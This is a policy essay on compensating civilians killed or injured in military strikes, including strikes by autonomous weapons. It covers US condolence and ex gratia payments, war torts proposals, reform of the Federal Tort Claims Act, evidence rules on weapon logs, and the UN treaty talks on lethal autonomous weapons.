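US forces have long made "solatia" payments in countries where an expression of sympathy is customary after a death, whoever was at fault. In Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders also made condolence payments from a fund for urgent relief and reconstruction. Congress's audit office counted about $29 million in condolence payments and $1.9 million in solatia made from 2003 to 2006. The usual maximum for a death was $2,500.

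Section 1213 of the defence act for 2020 replaced the condolence payments with a separate authority to make ex gratia payments. This authority allows up to $3 million a year, applies in any country and now runs through 2033, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*.

The US Department of Defense's 2020 *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians* allow the regional commander, such as the head of Central Command, to let subordinates approve payments. Ordinary authorised commanders can approve up to $5,000 for each person killed, injured or left with damaged property, and certain senior commanders can approve up to $15,000. Anything higher needs the approval of the regional commander or a designee. An offer should normally follow within 90 days, after legal advice.

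The commander has to establish that US or allied forces caused the harm, but not that anyone was at fault, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine selected the target. The rules describe the payments as "nominal" and forbid using them to compensate victims for their losses. Their main purpose is to win local support, so a commander also considers the aims of the mission. Two families with the same loss can therefore be treated differently if the United States needs local support only where one of them lives.

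In 2019, the last year before the new authority, the Pentagon made 611 payments totalling $1,644,116, according to Defense One (2020). More than 200 went to Afghans hurt while helping US forces, or to their survivors, and 336 were for damaged property. Only 71 were for deaths or injuries caused by US forces, although US air strikes in Afghanistan alone caused more than 750 documented civilian casualties that year.

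Of the 611 payments, 605 were made in Afghanistan and six in Iraq. In the first half of 2019 the Pentagon acknowledged 21 civilian deaths in Syria, but The Intercept (2020) found no sign of those deaths in the payment records. Luke Hartig, a former White House counterterrorism official, told the publication that troops on the ground make it easier to assess damage and deliver money, but he doubted that this justified paying nothing elsewhere. If autonomous weapons let armies fight with fewer troops on the ground, assessing damage and delivering money will more often be difficult.

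### Kunduz and Kabul

The best-known payments followed two US strikes in Afghanistan, neither of which involved an autonomous weapon. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a building the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had moved off its planned position, and its targeting system pointed the crew to an empty field, so they searched by eye for a building that fitted the description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

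The military paid $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. The payments for all 42 deaths came to $252,000, compared with the $5.7 million it approved for rebuilding the hospital. It disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none. It also published a redacted investigation report, which gave the families an account of the mistake that does not normally come with a condolence payment. MSF wanted an independent inquiry as well.

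On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Drone crews had followed his car for hours, believing he was preparing a bombing. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then apologised after journalists showed who he was. In October it offered condolence payments and help to leave Afghanistan but did not publish an amount, and a year later the survivors had reportedly received no money. An Air Force review blamed errors in carrying out the strike and found no violation of law.

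The United States can pay far more when it chooses to. In January 2015 a US drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan killed Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker the group was holding hostage. The US government agreed to pay his family €1.185 million, about 200 times what it paid for each death at Kunduz. Italy is a US ally, and its government could press for an answer.

### What other states have paid

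In 2010 Germany paid $5,000 each to 86 families over the tanker bombing near Kunduz, without accepting liability. Families who later sued for more received nothing beyond that payment.

Britain ran a military claims office in Helmand, where Afghans could seek compensation without going to court. According to records obtained by the charity Action on Armed Violence, the Ministry of Defence paid about £688,000 for 289 civilian deaths between 2006 and 2013, an average of roughly £2,400. One family received £104.17 for a death and damaged property.

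The Netherlands has refused individual payments over Hawija but spent about €4.4 million on rebuilding projects there. Such projects can help people who cannot prove what they lost, but a repaired power line does not help someone who has moved away.

### Yemen and Minab

In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) accepts that three US air strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. For each strike, it records that an ex gratia payment was "not appropriate", without giving a reason. Payments of $5,000 for each person killed or injured would have cost $1.98 million, within the annual limit.

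US staff could not safely visit the sites or interview witnesses, and the Houthis, who control the area, might have seized the money. These difficulties were real, but the department was confident enough of the facts to publish the number of dead, and it could have tried to pay through an aid organisation or offered to pay later.

The United States has not publicly offered the Minab families anything, and the usual 90-day period ended in May. The 2020 regulations bar payments to residents of a country whose population "as a whole" is at war with the United States, and a commander could decide that this describes Iran. But the rule is part of a test of whether the recipient is "friendly to the United States", a requirement that Congress removed from the statute in 2021, according to Center for Civilians in Conflict. The Pentagon had planned to replace the regulations by February 2022 but still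 uses them. A commander who wanted to pay could therefore argue that the rule is out of date.

The unfinished investigation gives the Pentagon another reason to wait. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) calls for reparations and reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings. The bill would pressure the Pentagon to explain the strike but would not compensate victims.

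In March, China said its Red Cross would give the pupils' parents $200,000 as "condolences and compensation", according to eKantipur's *China to provide $200,000 to families of Iranian school attack victims* (2026). That is about $1,700 for each of the 120 pupils the Minab prosecutor counted. Iran has demanded reparations from the United States and Israel, and Press TV reported on the families' first civil court hearing in Tehran on 30 November.

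### The civilian harm plan

In August 2022, partly in response to the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent civilian harm and respond to it better. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, the plan called for 133 actions by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. These included putting specialists in each regional command, training "red teams" to challenge mistaken target identifications, and building a single database of civilian harm. Congress also required the department to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and studies past mistakes.

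By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. But fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide until December 2024 which offices were responsible for which actions.

The work then largely stopped. In February 2025 senior officials proposed abolishing the centre or cutting it sharply, and the Army ended funding for the database, which was due to start operating that October. ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program, poll showed* reports that Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut most of the staff, keep a small office in Washington or close the programme. None chose to close it, and two rejected all three options. The programme nevertheless shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central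 Command had said it needed at least nine specialists but was left with one.

The centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and some of the remaining staff developed an AI assistant that analyses where civilians are, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut assessment time by 97%. That speed would be valuable in a fast campaign, but it would not have helped at Minab if the assistant had relied on the same outdated record.

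The cuts affect payments as well as prevention, because a commander can't offer money until someone confirms that US forces caused the harm. Fifteen other reported incidents in Yemen were still under review in February 2026. An official quoted in The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) asked how one person who had not finished the Yemen cases would get through hundreds from Iran.

Federal law still requires the department to have and follow a civilian casualty policy, and to operate the centre. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the centre. A year later the inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, and recommended a plan to meet the statutory requirements. The undersecretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, did not agree that one was needed, but in April 2026 he had proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, partly to handle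 investigations and payments. In August the department was still considering his proposal.

### Is a discretionary payment worth having?

For a family that has lost its main earner, speed can matter more than the size of the award. The families of the Iran Air passengers waited nearly eight years for a settlement, whereas a commander can offer $5,000 within weeks. The family also doesn't need a lawyer, the weapon's logs or the supplier's training data to receive the commander's payment, which is a considerable advantage when nobody outside the military can find out why a machine fired.

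A payment can also recognise a loss, though money alone does this badly. Relatives of the two bin Ali Jaber men killed in Yemen said a Yemeni security official had handed the family $100,000 in cash. They still sued, and offered to drop the case for an apology. The 2020 regulations warn that some recipients may feel "antagonized or offended" by an offer.

Most of the drawbacks come from the commander's discretion. A family cannot appeal a refusal or demand the reasons for it. The military must keep a written record of the facts behind each approved offer, but it does not have to give that record to the family. Congress has improved its own oversight, and since 2023 the Pentagon must also tell it about pending and refused requests. A published payment scale and an independent appeal would make the system fairer without requiring proof of fault, although a fixed scale would make it harder to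 pay more to a family with unusual losses.

Ex gratia payments are probably too small to give anyone a financial reason to repair a faulty system. Suppose a repair costs $10 million and would prevent 100 deaths. At $5,000 a death, the military would save $500,000 in payments, far less than the repair cost. At about $249,000 a death, the average for the Iranian victims of Iran Air Flight 655, it would save almost $25 million. The office that bought the software would not bear even the $500,000, because ex gratia payments come from a central Pentagon account. Armies do have other reasons to avoid killing civilians.

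Some evidence suggests that payments to victims reduce insurgent violence. In a 2020 study of the Iraq war, the political scientist Daniel Silverman found that condolence payments were associated with less insurgent violence after US-led forces had harmed civilians. Jason Lyall found a similar effect for aid to Afghan victims. These studies support the military's own reason for paying, but they did not measure whether the forces that paid became more careful.

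No study appears to have isolated the effect of payments on how the paying army behaves. There is better evidence that stricter rules on the use of force reduce civilian deaths. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal limited air strikes on Afghan houses, and the UN recorded 596 civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces that year, 28% fewer than in 2008. Other things changed in the war too, so the new rules may not explain the whole fall. Commanders were already making condolence payments before the fall began.

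## Which reforms have been proposed, and would they work?

The farmer whom the patrol drone shot in a foreign war zone could lose his case because the army broke no rule, because no court will hear him, or because the evidence he needs is secret. Reformers have proposed changes to address each problem. The most ambitious would make states pay for civilian harm in war even when they broke no rule, while others would change a single statute or rule of evidence. States have not adopted any of them for autonomous weapons, and the treaty talks in Geneva have focused on human control rather than compensation.

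### Two versions of war torts

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a new category of legal wrong called a "war tort". It would be a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. The same attack could be both a war tort and a war crime.

States already owe reparation for such violations, as Crootof acknowledges, so part of the proposal is only a new name. She thinks the name matters because people now call almost any civilian death in war a "war crime", which suggests that nothing serious has happened unless somebody is guilty. Governments might also find it easier to admit fault than guilt. The United States offered money to the families of the Iran Air passengers soon after the *Vincennes* shot down their plane, but it rejected Iran's description of the attack as a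 massacre.

More importantly, a state would be strictly liable for its autonomous weapons, so a victim would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

In 2022 Crootof published a second article, also called *War Torts*, which goes much further. It would make states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts in armed conflict, whatever weapon they used. The international lawyer Michael Reisman had argued since the 1990s that an army should compensate civilians it injures by accident, even if it obeyed the law. His *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* (2013) returned to why a lawful attack should leave those civilians with no remedy.

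The farmer's claim could depend on which of Crootof's two versions applied. The 2016 version still requires a violation. If the law excuses reasonable mistakes, a careful army that mistook his shovel for a rifle has not committed a violation, and strict liability does not help him. The 2022 version would cover him whether or not there was a violation. It would also cover the families of the children killed in Minab. The 2016 version would not, because it was for autonomous weapons and people chose that target. Neither version would help the fisherman, the resident near the test range or a soldier injured in an exercise, because none of them was a civilian harmed in an armed conflict.

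### Why strict liability?

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that somebody designed, tested or used the weapon carelessly. Crootof's main argument is that this will be nearly impossible when the weapon's behaviour is unpredictable. Courts developed strict liability for defective products partly because consumers had similar trouble proving what had gone wrong in a factory.

She also compares autonomous weapons to activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. Many legal systems apply strict liability to such activities, so whoever carries them out pays for accidents even if they took care. Under a negligence rule, a state that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however often it uses the weapon. Under strict liability, every use adds to what the state can expect to pay, which gives it a reason to consider whether to use the weapon at all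 and to protect the weapon against hackers.

Larger awards create stronger incentives. Take again the army whose software proposes 1,000 buildings as targets, 20 of them wrongly, and suppose that each wrong strike kills five civilians. At about $249,000 a death, the average in the Iran Air settlement, the state would owe $24.9 million. Any army that cared about the money would have an analyst spend 15 minutes checking each building, because those 250 hours of work would prevent three quarters of the mistakes and save about $18.7 million.

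But the same liability adds only about $25,000 to the average cost of a strike, and a Tomahawk missile costs more than $1 million. Strict liability at this level would give an army good reason to check its targets but very little reason to attack fewer of them.

Having to pay damages may not influence armies as it does companies. *Frameworks for Accountability* (Abraham, 2023) reports that Crootof herself doubts war torts would directly make states more careful. The better argument for strict liability is therefore about who should bear the loss. When nobody was careless, a negligence rule leaves the whole loss with the victim. Strict liability moves it to the state, which chose to use the weapon and can spread the cost among its taxpayers.

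### Objections to war torts

Governments might come to see payment as permission to kill civilians. People sometimes treat a penalty as a price. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six day-care centres in Haifa introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

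Under Crootof's proposal, war torts would exist alongside war crimes, so paying a family would not make an unlawful attack lawful or protect the officer who ordered it. In a study of daycare centers, parents had felt some obligation to pick up their children on time, and a fine for lateness seems to have replaced it. Unlike that fine, a payment to victims need not replace the duty to avoid killing civilians. But a government could use quick payments to make an investigation seem unnecessary, so payments and investigations would have to remain separate.

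Haim Abraham objects that Crootof applies a peacetime idea to war without adapting it. Crootof points out that people can lawfully keep a dog, build a reservoir or put on a fireworks display and still have to pay if it injures someone. Abraham replies that peacetime tort law starts from the rule that people may not injure each other without consent or authority, whereas the law of war permits some injuries. If states had to pay for all civilian harm as a wrong, the same death could be both permissible collateral damage and a wrongful loss.

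This is a good objection to calling lawful harm a wrong, but not to paying for it. States already pay for property they lawfully take, and they could also pay for injuries they lawfully cause. Crootof has suggested running two systems side by side, one in which victims sue over fault and an administrative one that pays them without requiring fault. Abraham thinks this is sensible.

Strict liability can also be hard on careful states, and the 2016 version could discourage them from using a safer weapon. Suppose soldiers on a mission would kill ten civilians through reasonable mistakes, and an autonomous weapon would kill five. If the state has to compensate only for the weapon's mistakes, it pays less by sending soldiers, although twice as many civilians die. The 2022 version avoids this problem because it treats deaths caused by soldiers and by autonomous weapons alike.

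The 2022 version has a different problem because an army could increase its enemy's bill by hiding rocket launchers among apartment blocks. Crootof allows a defence when victims knowingly took a risk, but it would not help the attacker if the residents had no choice. A tribunal could make the army that hid the launchers pay a share, but it would then have to decide who was to blame, which a no-fault system is meant to avoid.

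States would also worry about false claims. A family might invent a loss, or say that a dead fighter was a farmer. Small fixed payments, like those of the UN Compensation Commission, limit the risk of invented losses. Telling farmers from fighters is harder because many fighters wear no uniform, but the state often has video of the attack and could use it to contest a false claim. No-fault claims should be easier to check than negligence claims, because nobody has to investigate how the army tested its software.

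The objection that powerful states would refuse to join is harder to answer. Crootof notes that many states already make voluntary payments to victims, and that NATO members have agreed on how to compensate people injured by visiting forces. Both are weak evidence that states would accept war torts, because a voluntary payment costs little and creates no obligation, and the NATO agreement mostly concerns accidents among allies. A treaty on objects that fall from space provides better evidence.

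### The satellite that fell on Canada

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The state is liable for damage to another state's satellite in space only if it was at fault. The United States, Russia and China are parties.

On 24 January 1978, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris over a vast, thinly populated area. Nobody was injured. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million of that from the Soviet Union. Canada relied on the convention, among other rules, and did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without accepting liability.

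The case gives Crootof's proposal some support, because a military power paid a member of a rival alliance during the Cold War without the two having to settle why the satellite had failed. The convention's distinction between damage on the ground and damage in space also suits weapons fairly well. States that operate satellites have chosen to take part in a risky activity and people on the ground have not, which is roughly the difference between soldiers and civilians in a war zone.

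In other respects the analogy is poor. A satellite isn't meant to hit anyone, and one falling on another country is a rare accident, not part of a military campaign. Debris could land in any country, so even states that launch satellites gain something from the rule. But the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons would expect to pay for far more accidents than they suffered.

Other treaties, on nuclear accidents and oil spills, also impose strict liability but generally exclude damage from armed conflict, which suggests that states treat war differently. Even in peacetime, states have found it hard to agree on strict liability. Crootof cites the legal scholar Noah Sachs, who found that states had negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage but that few had come into force.

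The Space Liability Convention would not let the farmer bring his own claim either, because only states can claim under it. It also does not cover injuries to the launching state's own citizens. If negotiations do not settle a claim within a year, either state can demand a claims commission, but the commission's award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound by it.

### Who would hear the claims and pay them?

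In 2016 Crootof suggested a general treaty on autonomous weapons, with a separate protocol on liability and perhaps a special tribunal. A state that refuses to let the International Court of Justice hear cases against it might accept a court that deals only with these weapons, because doing so would not expose it to other lawsuits.

She also proposed independent "International Representative Plaintiffs", who would decide which cases to bring on behalf of victims, much as prosecutors decide which crimes to charge. This would help the farmer if his government did not pursue his claim, since he probably couldn't afford to sue a foreign army himself. But a treaty would have to create these officials, and a state that did not want to face claims could refuse to join it.

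Crootof considered whether one country could act alone by letting its courts hear war tort claims from anywhere in the world. She preferred a treaty, because such suits cause diplomatic conflict. Foreign state immunity would be an even greater obstacle.

*Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) compares tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds, national courts and mixtures of these. It criticises creating a new body after each crisis, as Ukraine's supporters are doing, because such a body helps only the victims of that conflict, who tend to be politically popular. A standing commission would be open to a family whose case never made the news. The International Law Association, a worldwide society of lawyers, did some of the preparatory work in 2014, when it adopted procedural principles for bodies that handle reparation claims from armed conflicts.

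A commission can decide what a victim should receive, and a victims' fund would pay it from money that states contributed in advance. This would especially help people who cannot prove which member of a coalition bombed them, like the two Iraqis who have asked the Netherlands about a strike in 2015. But if every state contributed the same amount regardless of its record, careful states would pay for careless ones. The fund could try to recover money from the state that caused the harm, but that state might refuse to pay.

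Getting enough money is also difficult. The International Criminal Court's trust fund for victims depends heavily on voluntary contributions. Ukraine's planned fund has an advantage because countries friendly to Ukraine have frozen Russian assets. A fund for people harmed by American or Chinese weapons would have nothing comparable.

Abraham's *Frameworks for Accountability* would give the right to reparation under international law only to states, and only when the attacker has broken the law of war. The farmer would have to rely on his government to seek reparation, unless he could sue in a national court.

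### Amending the Federal Tort Claims Act

Abraham wants national courts to hear such claims. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that states' near-total immunity for wartime torts rests on policy rather than legal doctrine or theory, and that the policy reasons are not good enough. Crootof's proposed treaty could also require its members to create liability in their own law, which might require them to waive their sovereign immunity.

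The combatant activities and foreign country exceptions in the U.S. Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) would each bar the farmer's claim, so Congress would have to change at least those two to help him. Even then, the government could argue that its choice of software was a protected policy decision. Gregory Sisk's proposal to protect only actual policy judgments would make that argument harder and would also help the resident near the test range.

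In 2013, the law professor Stephen Vladeck suggested that Congress let people sue for damages over unlawful drone strikes. Congress was then discussing a special court to approve targets in advance, but he thought judges were better suited to reviewing strikes afterwards. Even nominal damages could be enough, because the main purpose would be a ruling on whether the government had obeyed the law. Such a ruling would have suited the bin Ali Jaber family, who did not ask for damages, but it would do much less for a farmer who can no longer work. Vladeck was concerned with deliberate killings, so a victim of faulty software might have trouble showing that the strike was unlawful.

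Opponents of lawsuits over combat fear that soldiers will hesitate and that commanders will spend their time giving evidence. Abraham's research on whether tort liability changes how states fight gives some reason to doubt the first fear. But if liability has little effect on how armies fight, it is also unlikely to make them much more careful, so supporters of reform who cite this research cannot also promise that lawsuits will prevent many deaths. The burden on commanders is a better reason for caution, though Congress could reduce it by sending claims to an administrative body, as it did for military medical malpractice.

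Congress has previously widened the government's liability to cover victims of abusive federal raids and military malpractice. Most of the people who benefited were Americans whose representatives had a reason to listen to them. Congress therefore seems more likely to widen liability for soldiers injured by faulty software than for foreign civilians.

### Logs and the burden of proof

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, suggested in 2013 that states should be allowed to use autonomous weapons only on certain conditions. The conditions included deciding in advance who is responsible for a weapon, fitting it with recording devices, and reviewing the footage every time it kills someone, whether a soldier or a civilian.

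Recordings help the farmer only if someone outside the army can see them, so he also needs a rule for when the state refuses to produce them.

Under the European Commission's abandoned AI Liability Directive, which covered civilian AI, if a defendant ignored a court's order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Secrecy now generally hurts the victim, but a similar rule for weapons would make it hurt the defendant.

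The ICJ took a step in this direction in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to compensate the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Abraham explains that the state alleging a fact must normally prove it, but the Court said it could shift that burden to the side better placed to establish the fact. For injuries in the territory Uganda had occupied, Congo needed to prove only that the injury had happened, and Uganda then had to show that its failures as the occupying power were not the cause. The Court was also willing to award overall sums for mass injuries without proof of each injury.

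Abraham criticises the ruling because its exceptions are so flexible that states can't predict when they will apply. Judge Patrick Robinson wrote that the overall sums seemed to be "snatched from thin air". The ruling is also of limited use for autonomous weapons, because the Court requires stronger evidence to find that a state broke the law than to calculate compensation, and the farmer's lawyers would mainly need help proving the breach.

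A rule that missing logs count against the state would be clearer, but armies could reasonably object that logs can contain military secrets and that a drone may lose its data in a crash that is nobody's fault. A judge could read secret logs in private, and could let the state prove that a loss was genuine and that it had taken reasonable steps to keep a copy.

Of these reforms, this one seems to offer victims the most relative to the burden it puts on states. It does not require states to pay for lawful harm, and a careful army could use its logs to defend itself against claims. An army also needs good recordings to correct its software. But the rule would matter only in a court or commission that could hear the case. To help the farmer, it would have to come with a change to the FTCA's exceptions or a new international body.

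### The treaty talks in Geneva

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) is drafting a *Rolling text* under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In the December 2025 version, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under this draft, states must make individuals accountable through a human chain of command and have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the law of war. They should also give operators training and displays they can understand.

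The draft would not give victims a claim. It does not mention compensation, a tribunal or a duty to keep logs. The state would investigate itself and would not have to publish its findings or tell the family. Supporters of the treaty have mostly sought accountability through control of the weapon. Stop Killer Robots told the group in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026).

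Other parts of the draft could still help a claimant prove a breach. They would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. The draft also says that states "should" review any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. If the army that shot the farmer had updated its drone without a new review, his lawyers could point to a specific failure. But "should" is weaker than "must", and the draft isn't binding.

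By September 2025, 42 countries had said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. A year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticized the UN expert group's final report for not fully reflecting its progress, but considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

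The decision fell to the convention's review conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. According to JURIST, campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. These governments argued that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that select targets. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already covers the technology.

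Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate weakened during the week. A clear majority initially supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its main terms were in dispute. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, delegates considered a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 both were gone. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding.

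Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". It is some progress, but any one state can still block the result, and two of the largest military powers have shown they are willing to.

Russia and the United States have a point when they say that the law already applies to autonomous weapons. But victims usually have no court that can hear their case and no way to obtain the evidence. The review conference's decision does not require the experts to address either problem.

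Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to look outside the convention. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty. The cluster munitions treaty requires each member to provide help, such as medical care, to victims in areas under its control. That duty falls on the country where the victims live rather than the one that dropped the bombs. If states copied this rule for autonomous weapons, the farmer might get treatment from his own government and still have no claim against the state whose drone shot him.
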